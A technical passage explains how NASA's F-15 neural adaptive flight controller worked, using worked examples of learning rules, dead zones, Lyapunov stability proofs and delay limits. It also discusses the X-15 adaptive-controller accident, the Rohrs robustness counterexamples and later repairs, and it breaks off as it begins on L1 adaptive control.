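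The tolerable level of harm depends on who is exposed to it. Jacklin conceded that a military operator flying in restricted airspace might accept a certain rate of such failures, while a commercial operator could not. The case for learning is even easier to make for the spacecraft that Gupta and colleagues considered. A probe on a long mission may be more likely to suffer a fault than an airliner on a single flight, nobody can repair it, and losing it need not kill anyone.

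### Switching on the learner after a failure

One way to address the risk that learning does harm is to keep the network's weights fixed unless a detector reports a failure in the aircraft. A healthy aircraft is then exposed to that risk only when the detector gives a false alarm.

At the same illustrative failure rate, if the detector catches 80 per cent of the treatable failures and learning saves half of those, the benefit falls to 4 × 10⁻⁹ aircraft per hour. If a learner switched on by mistake destroys one healthy aircraft in a thousand, false alarms must be rarer than 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one in 250,000 hours, to break even. That rate is far easier to test than one in 200 million hours, which is the main attraction of the idea. The one-in-a-thousand figure would need its own evidence, which engineers could gather by deliberately switching the learner on in healthy aircraft.

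Whether the system does more good than harm then depends on the detection threshold. Suppose the detector gives one false alarm every 500,000 hours. The harm is 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, half the benefit. If engineers make the detector more sensitive, so that it catches 95 per cent of failures but gives ten times as many false alarms, the benefit rises to 4.75 × 10⁻⁹ per hour and the harm to 2 × 10⁻⁸. The system would then destroy about four aircraft for each one it saves.

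A detector also has to recognise failures that nobody listed, or it is open to the same objection as gain tables. The F-15 team used a simple trigger that needs no list. They flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator with no failures simulated, recorded the errors, and set thresholds 20 per cent above them. Bosworth calls the range below each threshold a dead zone. The network adjusted a weight only when the corresponding error left its dead zone, and stopped when the error came back inside.

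Dead zones also help when everything is working well, because an algorithm can still learn the wrong thing then. Jacklin explains that near the right command, the changes in control are so small that the algorithm may mistake sensor noise for the aircraft's response. A dead zone avoids this by stopping the learning at such times. Jacklin also warns that the effect of such measures is difficult to verify by analysis.

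But a large error is an imperfect sign of damage. A violent manoeuvre or gust outside the simulated range could start the learning on an undamaged aircraft. Damage that causes little error in level flight may go unnoticed until the pilot needs the missing surface, and by then some of the time before the deadline has passed. The crew could switch the learner on by hand instead, but they would have to do it in the first confused seconds of an emergency.

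A learner that stays off also gains almost no experience in service, so millions of uneventful hours would provide little evidence of how it behaves after a failure. Most of that evidence would have to come from simulations and deliberate tests.

### Evidence for the unforeseen

Those tests have the same problem that Jacklin raised against gain tables. If engineers cannot list all the possible damage for a table, they cannot list it for a test plan either. A team can simulate thousands of jammed surfaces and missing wing sections, but somebody had to think of each case, and a gain table could in principle include it.

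This does not make the argument self-defeating, because a table needs an entry for the failure that actually occurs and a way to identify it, whereas a test plan needs only a sample from which engineers can reasonably generalise. That generalisation is hard to justify for a nonlinear system, in which a small change in the damage or the settings may produce a very different result.

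## How a neural adaptive flight controller works

The Generation 2 controller on NASA's F-15 is mostly conventional, with a neural network that corrects its commands. The controller's ability to handle unforeseen damage depends on which corrections the network can represent and how quickly it learns a good one.

### From the stick to the control surfaces

When the pilot moves the stick sideways to roll the aircraft, a reference model turns the movement into a target. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, give a model for roll that amounts to

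τṗ_ref = −p_ref + Kδ

Here p_ref is the target roll rate, the dot means "rate of change", and δ is the stick position. The constant K sets the final roll rate for a given stick position, and τ sets how quickly the target gets there. If Kδ is 5 degrees per second and τ is half a second, the target reaches 3.2 degrees per second after half a second and 4.3 after one second, then levels off at 5. The pitch model also has a frequency and a damping value, because an aircraft's nose tends to bob slightly before it settles.

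The engineers chose these values to give the pilot the best handling grade. The values don't change after damage, so the controller still steers the response of a damaged aircraft toward that of an undamaged one.

The reference model also supplies the acceleration that the aircraft should have at each moment. The next step, dynamic inversion, works out which control command would produce it. It uses a simplified model of the aircraft:

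ẋ = Ax + Bu

In this equation, x is a list of measured motions such as roll rate and pitch rate, and u is the control command. A describes how the present motion affects the acceleration, and B describes how strongly the controls affect it. Solving for the command gives

u = B⁻¹(ẋ_c − Ax)

where ẋ_c is the acceleration the controller wants. With a single axis, multiplying by B⁻¹ simply means dividing by B.

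Suppose an aircraft's roll rate p, in degrees per second, obeys ṗ = −2p + 10u. The first term is the air's resistance to rolling, and the second is the effect of the control command u. If the aircraft is rolling at 3 degrees per second, the controller can increase the rate by 4 degrees per second each second by setting u = (4 + 6)/10 = 1.

Suppose damage halves the effect of the controls, so the 10 becomes 5. The same command gives −6 + 5 = −1, and the roll slows down when it should speed up. Rysdyk and Calise (2005), in *Robust Nonlinear Adaptive Flight Control for Consistent Handling Qualities*, call the gap between the intended and the actual acceleration the inversion error. Here it is 5. Undamaged aircraft have inversion errors too, because the model is approximate. In the F-15 design that Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues described in 2006, the inversion initially used constants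 for one flight condition, although the real values change with speed and altitude.

A conventional proportional-integral-derivative controller corrects part of the resulting error. Its output, U_dd, has the three-term form given earlier for a control command, with fixed gains, and the error is the target rate minus the actual one. The acceleration that goes into the inversion is then

ẋ_c = ẋ_ref + U_dd − U_ad

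The last term, U_ad, is the neural network's output. Because the controller subtracts it, a negative output strengthens the command.

Finally, the controller divides the command among the control surfaces. The F-15 has two stabilators, horizontal tail surfaces that move as a whole. They move together to pitch the nose up or down. To roll the aircraft, they move in opposite directions, and the ailerons on the wings move too. If the left stabilator jams, a pitch command moves only the right one. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report that this produces half the expected pitching moment, or turning force, and a strong unwanted roll.

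For yaw, the left-right movement of the nose, Generation 2 used a conventional yaw damper instead of dynamic inversion, and the network learned from the damper's rudder command rather than from a tracking error.

The cycle repeats 80 times a second. The network runs on a separate computer, and its exchange with the flight computer takes four or five cycles, so its correction is about a twentieth of a second late.

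### The network as a set of adjustable gains

The network calculates its output as

U_ad = WᵀB_a

B_a is a list of inputs and W is a list of weights. The raised T means multiplying each input by its weight and adding the results, as in the single neuron described earlier.

The F-15's network is a sigma-pi network, named after the Greek letters that mathematicians use for sums and products. In its full form, it multiplies inputs together before weighting them. With three inputs, it has eight terms: a constant, x₁, x₂, x₃, x₁x₂, x₁x₃, x₂x₃ and x₁x₂x₃.

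The products are useful because aerodynamic forces depend on combinations of variables. The force from an elevator, for example, is roughly proportional to its deflection times the square of the airspeed. A network with that product among its terms can learn a single weight that works at every speed. In the tiltrotor version of the design, Rysdyk and Calise sorted the inputs into three groups (airspeed, motion and control signals, and pitch attitude) and multiplied every member of each group by every member of the others.

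But if every input can combine with all the others, each added input doubles the number of terms, so six inputs give 64 and ten give 1,024. The F-15 team left the products out to limit the number of weights, according to Burken, Hanson and colleagues in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*. They add that this made the effect of each input easier to analyse, and tended to speed up learning and reduce the disturbances that learning causes.

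The networks that flew were therefore plain weighted sums, with six inputs for roll, seven for pitch and ten for yaw, or 23 weights in all. The roll network's inputs were:

- the roll command before the network's correction, ẋ_ref + U_dd
- the present roll error
- the accumulated roll error
- the pitch command
- the yaw command
- a constant of 1

The pitch network had the equivalent list plus the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air.

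Burken and colleagues match these inputs to types of damage. Sensor readings such as the angle of attack help when the airframe behaves differently, which is a change in A. Control commands help when a control surface jams or loses force, which is a change in B. The constant input lets the network hold a steady correction when the aircraft is out of balance.

In the one-axis example, a network whose inputs include the command and the roll rate can cancel the damage exactly, with weights of −1 on the command and −2 on the roll rate. When the command is 4 and the roll rate is 3, the network's output is −4 − 6 = −10. Subtracting this from the command gives a corrected command of 14. The inversion then gives u = (14 + 6)/10 = 2, and the aircraft accelerates at −6 + 5 × 2 = 4, matching the original command. The correction has to be 10, although the inversion error was 5, because the damaged controls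 deliver only half of any correction.

The weights therefore act as changes to the controller's gains, as Bosworth and Williams-Hayes point out. They can also create links between axes that the original controller lacks. With a jammed stabilator, for instance, a suitable weight on the pitch command in the roll network applies a roll command whenever the pilot pitches the aircraft, opposing the roll that the jam would otherwise cause.

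This simplicity made the controller easier to analyse after the flights. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes held the weights constant at the values recorded at the end of a manoeuvre, then analysed the result as an ordinary fixed controller. They could also change one weight at a time to see its effect.

However, the simplification removed the main theoretical reason for using a neural network. In their conference slides, Burken and colleagues justify neural networks as universal approximators, meaning they can represent practically any relationship. A weighted sum cannot do this. For example, if damage produces a force that depends on speed times elevator position, the sum can match it only around one speed and has to relearn as the aircraft slows to land. In this respect, the flown network was closer to an ordinary adaptive controller with a few adjustable numbers than to the general-purpose learner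 that the adaptation argument usually assumes.

The choice of network can make a large difference. Perhinschi, Burken and colleagues, in *Performance Comparison of Different Neural Augmentation for the NASA Gen_2 IFCS F-15*, simulated the aircraft with three networks: a sigma-pi network with the product terms, one with a hidden layer of nonlinear neurons, and one that added neurons where its estimates were poor. They measured the standard deviation of the tracking error, in degrees per second, after the right stabilator locked at −4 degrees with no pilot input:

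| Network | Roll error | Pitch error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 | 0.87 |
| Sigma-pi with products | 1.69 | 0.71 |
| Hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Growing network | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The sigma-pi network improved pitch but made roll worse, while the other two networks improved both. When the stabilator locked at +8 degrees, the aircraft was unstable with the sigma-pi network, as it was with no network, but the other two kept it under control. The published results are not fully reliable, because the sigma-pi network's figures for an undamaged aircraft are identical to those for one of the failures, probably through a copying error. The duplication does not affect the two cases described here. The comparison doesn't show how the simpler version that flew would have ranked.

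### The learning rule

While the network is learning, its weights change at the rate

Ẇ = −G(Z B_a + L|Z|W)

Each symbol has a fairly simple meaning:

- **Ẇ** is the rate of change of the weights. At each step, the computer multiplies it by 0.0125 seconds and adds the result to the old weights.
- **G** is the adaptation gain, which sets how fast the network learns.
- **Z** is the learning signal. For pitch and roll it combines the tracking error, its accumulated value and its rate of change, much as U_dd does but with separate gains.
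- **B_a** is the list of inputs.
- **L** sets the strength of a damping term that limits the growth of the weights.

The first term, Z B_a, changes each weight in proportion to the error times that weight's input. Suppose the aircraft rolls too slowly after the pilot asks for a roll to the right. The error and the command are both positive, so their product is positive, and the minus sign in front of G makes the weight more negative. The controller subtracts the network's output, so the roll command becomes stronger. If an input is zero, this term does not change its weight, so the network associates errors with the inputs that accompany them.

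The second term, L|Z|W, is a damping term that pulls every weight back towards zero while there is an error. If the error keeps the same sign and the input stays constant, the weight eventually reaches a size of B_a/L, where the two terms cancel. For their 2006 design, Burken and colleagues also describe a function that squeezes each input into the range from −1 to 1. With such inputs, the damping term stops a weight from growing beyond 1/L.

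The damping term must use the absolute value |Z| because plain Z would enlarge the weights, rather than shrink them, whenever the learning signal was negative. When the signal is zero, both terms vanish and the weights keep their learned values.

### A worked example with one gain

A single adjustable gain is enough to show how this kind of learning behaves. Take the same one-axis aircraft, leave out the inversion and the conventional error correction, and let the control command be the pilot's input r times a gain k:

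- Healthy aircraft: ṗ = −2p + 10u
- Damaged aircraft: ṗ = −2p + 5u
- Reference model: ṗ_ref = −2p_ref + 10r
- Controller: u = kr
- Learning rule: k̇ = −γ(p − p_ref)r

The learning rule corresponds to the first term of the F-15's rule, with γ in place of G. The error is the actual rate minus the target, which has the opposite sign from the F-15's error, because k adds to the command while the F-15 subtracts its network's output.

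The gain k starts at 1, which is right for the healthy aircraft. With r = 1, the healthy aircraft settles at 5 degrees per second, where air resistance balances the controls. The damaged aircraft settles at 2.5 degrees per second and can reach 5 only if k rises to 2.

Suppose the damaged aircraft is already rolling steadily at 2.5 degrees per second when learning starts, with γ = 0.2. For simplicity, let the controller update ten times a second instead of 80. At the first step the error is −2.5, so k increases by 0.2 × 2.5 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.05. The following steps are:

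| Time (s) | Roll rate p | Error p − p_ref | Gain k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.500 | −2.500 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 2.500 | −2.500 | 1.050 |
| 0.2 | 2.525 | −2.475 | 1.100 |
| 0.3 | 2.570 | −2.430 | 1.150 |
| 0.4 | 2.631 | −2.369 | 1.198 |

The roll rate responds slowly because k has to change before the aircraft can accelerate. With updates at the F-15's rate, the roll rate reaches about 3.2 degrees per second after one second, 4.5 after three and 4.9 after five, when k is about 1.98.

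A larger γ doesn't necessarily make the aircraft settle sooner. For a constant r, the equations combine into one for the error e = p − p_ref:

ë + 2ė + 5γr²e = 0

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. Raising γ makes the spring stiffer but leaves the friction unchanged. At γ = 0.2 and r = 1, the error dies away without oscillating. At γ = 2, the roll rate overshoots to 5.9 after about a second, then oscillates around the target, and the oscillations take just as long to die away. This is a simple version of the oscillation that Jacklin associated with fast adaptation.

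The pilot's input appears squared in the equation, so the controller learns nothing while the stick is centred, and a γ that suits one size of stick movement may be wrong for another. With the same γ, the error takes more than three minutes to fall by about two-thirds at r = 0.1, but oscillates at r = 3.

An ordinary integral term, which does no learning, would also bring the damaged aircraft up to 5 degrees per second by gradually adding 1 to the command, for a total of 2. But if the pilot then reversed the stick to r = −1, the total would be −1 + 1 = 0, and the aircraft would only stop rolling until the integral had unwound. A controller that has learned k = 2 immediately commands −2. Learning therefore removes the steady error and also corrects the response to the pilot's next movement.

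### Dead zones and weight limits

The F-15's dead zones, set at 120 per cent of the errors seen with no failure, stopped the network from adjusting to small errors. Generation 2 had a separate dead zone for each of its 23 weights. One weight could therefore change while another stayed fixed, and this later caused trouble in flight.

Suppose that gusts and delays push the healthy one-axis aircraft's roll rate up to 0.25 degrees per second away from its target. The 120 per cent rule then gives a dead zone of 0.3 degrees per second. After the damage, with r = 1, learning stops once the roll rate is within 0.3 of its target. By then k is about 1.93, and the aircraft settles at 4.8 degrees per second, which is close enough for most purposes.

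With r = 0.1, the target is 0.5 degrees per second and the damaged aircraft reaches 0.25. This error is inside the dead zone, so k stays at 1. A pilot making only small corrections would keep getting half the expected response, unless an earlier, larger movement had already caused the controller to adjust k. Pilots rely on small corrections for precise tasks such as flying in formation.

Limits on the weights protect against errors that learning can't remove. Suppose the damaged aircraft's control surface can't move beyond u = 1.5. With r = 1, the roll rate then levels off at 3.75, and the remaining error makes k grow by 0.25 every second. After a minute k is about 16, and even a small stick movement, r = 0.1, drives the surface to its limit. A cap on k prevents this. The damping term in the F-15's rule also helps, but a fixed limit is simpler to check.

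The cap also limits how much damage the network can correct. On the F-15, the main pitch weight, applied to the pitch command, was limited to −0.5. A jammed stabilator halves the pitching moment, and in the one-axis example, losing half the control effect required a weight of −1 on the command. The F-15's other weights and its conventional error correction would have had to supply the rest. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes explain that the limits gave the network restricted authority for the first flight tests. That was a sensible precaution with an unproven network, but it meant the tests could not show what the network would do with full authority.

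Larson and colleagues report that the gains, dead zones and weight limits were in configuration files, which the team could change without rebuilding the flight program. This made tuning easier, but changing a file could also alter how the aircraft learned, so testers had to check the settings as well as the code.

A large error is an imperfect sign of damage, so *Aircraft System Modeling Error and Control Error* (Kulkarni, Kaneshige and colleagues, 2012), a NASA patent, proposes looking at how the error shrinks. Suppose the conventional controller should reduce an error by a tenth at each step. If the error falls from 4 to 3.6, as expected, the network doesn't change its weights. If it falls only to 3.9, the network uses the unexpected 0.3 to adjust them. The patent illustrates the method on a detailed simulation of the F-15.

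### Direct and indirect adaptation

Generation 1 was an indirect adaptive controller that estimated the aircraft's derivatives, which amount to the entries in A and B. Generation 2 is a direct adaptive controller and does not detect that a stabilator has jammed.

In the one-axis example, an indirect controller can adapt much faster than a direct one. Suppose the damaged aircraft is not yet rolling and the command is u = 1. The roll rate starts to grow by 5 degrees per second each second, so the indirect controller can calculate that the control effect has fallen from 10 to 5. It sets k to 10/5 = 2 after one measurement, while the direct controller takes several seconds to get close to that value.

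This works only because the measurement is perfect and the control effect is known to be the only thing that has changed. If the measured acceleration could be wrong by ±1, the estimated control effect would be between 4 and 6, and k would be between 1.7 and 2.5. With a command of only 0.1, the same error would give an estimate anywhere from −5 to 15, and a negative estimate would imply that the controls worked backwards. A real indirect controller has to combine many measurements, preferably from large and varied movements. If the damage has also changed the air resistance, it needs readings at different roll rates to separate that change from the change in control effect.

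The controller then has to calculate new gains. According to Tech Briefs, the first F-15 system did this with an algorithm that solved the Riccati equation, a standard way to find the gains that best balance tracking error against control effort.

The direct controller's advantage is that it can start to improve the response before it has enough data for a reliable estimate. Kulkarni and colleagues argue that direct adaptation is typically much faster than the indirect approach, which is usually too slow for aircraft, but the example shows that it is not always faster.

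The disadvantage of a direct controller is that it produces only a set of weights, not a diagnosis. A large negative weight on the pitch command could mean that a surface has jammed, that part of it has broken off, or that the aircraft is flying more slowly than its model assumes. A diagnosis, such as an estimate that the elevator has lost half its effect, could help a crew choose a safer speed or decide how to land. On the El Al flight, such decisions might have mattered more than control corrections.

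## What stability proofs guarantee, and how adaptation can fail

In the one-gain example, the damaged aircraft's roll rate settled on its target for the few stick movements and learning rates tried. To find out whether it always will, control theorists use a method named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, which is also the basis of the stability proof for the F-15's network.

### A proof for one gain

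A ball rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction, so if nothing pushes it, it can never climb higher than its starting energy allows. We can know this without calculating the ball's path. Lyapunov's method applies the same reasoning to a controller. The designer looks for a quantity V that is zero when the system is in the desired state and positive otherwise, then shows that V never increases.

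The damaged aircraft obeys ṗ = −2p + 5kr, and its target obeys ṗ_ref = −2p_ref + 10r. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the behaviour of the error e = p − p_ref:

ė = −2e + 5(k − 2)r

The learning rule is k̇ = −γer, as before. A suitable V combines the error with the distance of k from its correct value, 2:

V = e²/2 + (5/2γ)(k − 2)²

Its rate of change is

V̇ = eė + (5/γ)(k − 2)k̇ = −2e² + 5(k − 2)re − 5(k − 2)er = −2e²

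The last two terms cancel, whatever the pilot does with the stick. V therefore falls whenever there is an error and never rises. The controller works without the numbers 5 and 2, which appear only in the proof.

Because V can't grow, e and k stay bounded. In the earlier example, e started at −2.5 and k at 1, with γ = 0.2, so V started at 15.6. The error can therefore never exceed 5.6 degrees per second, and k must stay between 0.9 and 3.1. The bound on the error is loose. It is larger than the 5 degrees per second that the pilot asked for, and the error in the example never exceeded 2.5.

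The error must also shrink to zero, as long as the stick movements stay within limits. V can fall by no more than its starting value, which caps the total of e² over time, and the error can't change fast enough to keep producing brief spikes. The last step uses Barbalat's lemma. *Adaptive Control* (Lavretsky, 2024), a lecture course by a Boeing engineer, covers the lemma alongside Lyapunov's method.

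The proof doesn't limit how long the error takes to fade, and a pilot with only a few seconds to save the aircraft needs such a limit. The proof holds whether the error fades in five seconds or takes minutes, as it does with small stick movements.

### Persistent excitation

V̇ depends on the error but not on k. Once the error reaches zero, V stops falling, even if k is still wrong. This is why the controller learns nothing while the stick is centred.

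The controller is guaranteed to find the right gain only if it has persistent excitation. For one gain, this means that every stretch of flight of some fixed length must contain a minimum amount of stick movement, measured by adding up r² over time. Jacklin notes that adaptive controllers need this to converge but often don't get enough of it, because they find a command that works before they finish learning.

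With several weights, the inputs must also vary independently. Suppose the controller has a second weight, c, on a constant input of 1, like the one in the F-15's network, so that u = kr + c. If the pilot holds the stick at r = 1, both inputs equal 1, so both weights change by the same amount. Starting from k = 1 and c = 0, they settle at k = 1.5 and c = 0.5, where the total command is 2 and the error is zero.

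Then the pilot reverses the stick to r = −1. The command becomes −1.5 + 0.5 = −1, but the damaged aircraft needs −2. The controller would have commanded the same −1 before it learned anything. From one steady roll, it could not tell a weak control from an aircraft that is out of balance. The F-15's roll network had six weights to separate in this way.

Engineers can supply the missing variety by adding a small test signal to the commands. Jacklin reports that this improves learning but makes steady control worse. The signal also disturbs an aircraft that may be barely under control.

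### Controls that work backwards

The proof holds only if the control effect is positive, whatever its size. Crossed connections or a wing that twists under load can reverse a control. If the aircraft then obeys ṗ = −2p − 5u, the correct gain is −2.

With r = 1 and k = 1, the aircraft rolls at −2.5 degrees per second when the target is +5. The error is −7.5, so the learning rule raises k, which makes the aircraft roll faster in the wrong direction. Once this is under way at γ = 0.2, the error doubles about every 1.7 seconds. With a fixed controller, the aircraft would still respond backwards, but its response to a given command would stay the same.

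A designer who knows the sign of the control effect can reverse the rule to match. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, proposes an adaptive law that includes the sign for this reason. But this kind of controller has to be given the sign, so it can't cope with every unforeseen failure on its own.

### Delay and fast learning

The faster the learning, the tighter the limit on the error that the proof guarantees. In the example, raising γ from 0.2 to 20 cuts that limit from 5.6 to about 2.5 degrees per second. When the loop contains delay, however, learning should be slower.

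Suppose each command takes τ seconds to reach the control surface. The terms in V̇ no longer cancel. What remains depends on how far k has moved during the delay, and a fast learner moves k further. For a constant r = 1, the error now obeys

ë(t) + 2ė(t) + 5γe(t − τ) = 0

Engineers test such an equation by looking for solutions that grow or shrink at a rate s, which must satisfy

s² + 2s + 5γ exp(−sτ) = 0

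At the edge of instability, the error oscillates at some frequency ω without growing or shrinking. Setting s = iω gives two conditions:

ω√(ω² + 4) = 5γ and τ = arctan(2/ω)/ω

The first gives the frequency, in radians per second, and the second gives the longest delay the loop can tolerate:

| γ | Frequency ω | Spare phase lag | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.49 | 76° | 2.7 s |
| 2 | 2.86 | 35° | 0.21 s |
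| 20 | 9.90 | 11° | 0.020 s |

The spare lag is an ordinary phase margin, which is meaningful here despite the changing gain because the equations are linear while the pilot holds the stick still. Faster learning makes the loop oscillate faster, which uses up the margin in two ways. The same delay takes up a larger part of each cycle, and the aircraft itself lags more at the higher frequency. For large γ, the longest delay the loop can tolerate is close to 0.4/γ.

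Four control cycles on the F-15 take 0.05 seconds in total. With that delay, the example is stable at γ = 2 but not at γ = 20, where the oscillation would double in size about every half second. It becomes unstable above γ ≈ 8 with a four-cycle delay and above about 6.5 with a five-cycle delay. The example shows why a designer can't keep raising the learning rate to save an aircraft that is diverging quickly. Its γ is not comparable with the F-15's adaptation gain, so these limits don't imply that the F-15 itself was close to instability.

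Larger stick movements have the same effect as faster learning. Raising r from 1 to 3 makes γ = 2 act like γ = 18 and reduces the tolerable delay from 0.21 to 0.022 seconds. A learning rate that kept the system stable in every test with moderate stick movements could therefore make it unstable when a frightened pilot pulls harder.

Delay caused a further problem in the Generation 2 design. One of the network's inputs contained the output of the conventional error correction, which the controller computes from the same error as the learning signal. The two usually have the same sign, so their product pushes the weight in only one direction. In Burken and colleagues' account, when the pilot moves the stick, delay makes the aircraft lag behind its target, which produces an error that no weight can remove. The weight grows anyway, the loop's gain rises, and the aircraft starts to oscillate. The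 oscillation adds to the error, so the weight grows faster, and the oscillation may continue after the pilot has stopped moving the stick. Weight limits and large dead zones were meant to contain this growth, but the weights still failed to settle in some flight tests.

### The X-15 accident

An adaptive controller contributed to a fatal accident long before anyone put a neural network in an aircraft. The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. The X-15-3, one of the three built, had Honeywell's MH-96 controller, which adjusted its own gains. It kept raising them until it detected an oscillation, then lowered them, so it always worked close to the edge of instability. With this method, the engineers didn't need a gain table, and the aircraft responded similarly at every speed and altitude. Dydek and colleagues report that pilots generally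 rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the other two.

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the X-15-3 on its 65th flight. About a minute after release, the motor of an experiment in the wingtip began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. The aircraft drifted off its heading and was pointing 15 degrees to the right at its peak altitude of 266,000 feet. On the way down, it entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin at 118,000 feet, diving upside down. According to NASA's biography of the pilot, *Michael J. Adams*, he had a good chance of landing from there.

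At that point the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation. Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* describes the control surfaces swinging to the ends of their travel at their maximum speed, 26 degrees per second. As the aircraft fell into denser air, each movement of the surfaces had a stronger effect, so the controller needed to lower the gain, but the limit cycle prevented it from doing so. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after the limit cycle started, and Adams died.

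The official accident board concluded that Adams had let the aircraft drift because he was distracted, misread his instruments and possibly had vertigo, and that the electrical fault had added to his workload. It found that the adaptive controller then caused the break-up. Its two main recommendations were to display the aircraft's heading in the control room and to screen pilots for susceptibility to vertigo.

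Dydek and colleagues asked whether a modern adaptive controller would have saved the aircraft. They simulated the X-15 with the MH-96, and modelled the electrical fault as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand surface that controlled both pitch and roll. The simulated aircraft drifted off heading, spun and showed the limit cycle. With a new controller, designed by Lyapunov's method, it survived the same fault and completed its manoeuvre. They concluded that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with such a controller.

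One simulated fault can't support that conclusion. The 80 per cent loss is an assumption, and NASA's biography describes control as only slightly degraded. The arcing also stopped 44 seconds before the limit cycle began. The simulated aircraft, unlike the real one, never recovered from the spin, so its limit cycle arose in different circumstances.

The new controller had advantages besides its proof. It used more measurements and a scheduled set of conventional gains, and its designers had planned for the fault they simulated, a loss of control effectiveness. The proof, by Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, guarantees that everything stays bounded only if the commands change slowly enough. The same group wrote more cautiously about the accident in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), describing how the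 controller and the aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

NASA engineers reviewed the accident again in 2014. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only aerospace accident to have killed a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. In their slides, Barshi and colleagues trace the accident to the untested experiment and to ground controllers who did not end the mission when they saw signs of trouble. They found no evidence that disorientation had affected Adams during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres.

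They also fault the MH-96 controller for its known tendency to go into limit cycles near its maximum gain, and for a design that let a failure in the adaptive system interfere with the pilot's control. Adams had switched to manual control but left the MH-96 on, although the procedure required him to switch it off. They think the limit cycle probably would not have happened if he had followed the procedure.

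Because the surfaces can move only so fast, a loop may be stable for small movements and oscillate after a large one. A surface limited to 26 degrees per second can follow an oscillation of one cycle every two seconds up to about 8 degrees either side of centre. Beyond that it falls behind, which adds lag, much as a delay does. Jeb Orr, who worked on the review, told NASA (2015) that his team had analysed the limit cycle with describing functions, a classical technique that predicts when such a loop will oscillate. He doubted that designers who relied on simulation alone would have found it.

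The X-15 accident is evidence against adaptation without a stability proof, and the aircraft's adaptive controller, the MH-96, was much simpler than a neural network. But the Lyapunov proof for the one-gain example would not have ruled out this failure, because it assumes that the control surfaces respond instantly and without limit.

### The Rohrs counterexamples

By the early 1980s, control theorists had stability proofs for many adaptive controllers. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) examined what happens when unmodelled dynamics violate the proofs' assumptions about the plant. These are fast behaviours that designers leave out of their equations, such as the lag of an actuator or the bending of a wing. They found that the error equations contained two "infinite-gain operators", meaning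 that a limited input could produce an unlimited response. Oscillating commands at certain frequencies could trigger this response.

This can happen in the one-gain example when the pilot moves the stick smoothly from side to side with the F-15's 0.05-second delay in the loop. The roll rate lags behind the stick because of the delay and the time the aircraft takes to respond. Once the total lag passes 90 degrees, the roll rate and the stick position have opposite signs for more than half of each cycle. On average, the learning rule then receives the same misleading signal as it does from a control that works backwards.

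In this example, the lag passes 90 degrees at 6.2 radians per second, or about one back-and-forth stick movement per second. If the pilot keeps moving the stick at that rate or faster, k grows without limit. A small γ slows the growth but doesn't stop it. A pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response fall out of phase, could produce such an input.

Rohrs and colleagues also considered disturbances that the controller can't measure. Suppose a sensor reads 0.3 degrees per second too low while the pilot holds a gentle r = 0.1. The controller keeps raising k to remove an error that isn't there, and over several minutes k drifts from 2, its correct value, to 3.2. The next full stick movement then makes the aircraft roll at 8 degrees per second instead of 5. In a controller that also adapts a feedback gain, the drift can continue until the loop becomes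 unstable.

The related thesis, *Adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, covered a wide class of algorithms, including self-tuning controllers and algorithms that work in discrete steps. The results caused a long argument. When Rohrs and colleagues published their version in a journal in 1985, an editor noted that the paper had spurred years of discussion and added a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström.

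### Repairs to the learning rule

Researchers responded by modifying the learning rules, according to a timeline from the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021). The simplest change is a dead zone, and a dead zone of 0.3 degrees per second would stop the drift in the sensor example.

The F-15's damping term, which engineers call error modification, works differently. In the one-gain example it changes the rule to

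k̇ = −γ(er + L|e|k)

Suppose an unknown disturbance changes the aircraft's roll acceleration by up to 1 degree per second squared, and L = 0.1. Without the damping term, V could rise whenever the error was below 0.5, however large k was. With it, V can rise only while the error is below 0.75 and k is between −0.7 and 2.7. Outside that region V must fall, so k can't drift indefinitely. The proof now guarantees only that the error stays bounded, not that it disappears. The proof for the F-15's network also guarantees only bounds.

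By limiting the weights, the damping term also restricts learning. Here it keeps k from rising above r/L while the aircraft is rolling too slowly. With r = 0.1 and L = 0.1, that limit is 1, so the controller never corrects for the damage during small stick movements. If it has already learned k = 2 from a larger movement, errors during the small ones gradually undo that learning.

Projection builds limits like those on the F-15's weights into the learning rule. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, uses projection to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics. The proof works because a controller whose gain is stuck at a limit behaves like an ordinary linear one. This directly addresses the problem Rohrs and colleagues raised. But the proof assumes a linear plant that doesn't change over time and whose full internal state the controller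 can measure. A damaged aircraft that is losing speed and height is only roughly linear and only roughly constant over time.

An adaptive controller needs a separate modification to handle control surfaces that reach the end of their travel. The controller that Dydek and colleagues designed calculates how much of the error comes from this known limit and adapts only to the rest.

### L1 adaptive control

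L1 adaptive control is designed to allow fast learning without loss of robustness. Hovakimyan, a control theorist at the University of Illinois, lists "separation between adaptation and robustness" among the method's themes in her lecture slides. The controller estimates the effect of the damage very quickly, but filters fast changes out of the correction before it reaches the control surfaces. The method is named after the L1 norm, which appears in its stability condition and measures the largest response a system can give to a limited input.

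In the one-axis aircraft, the damage acts like an unknown quantity σ added to the command:

ṗ = −2p + 10(u + σ)

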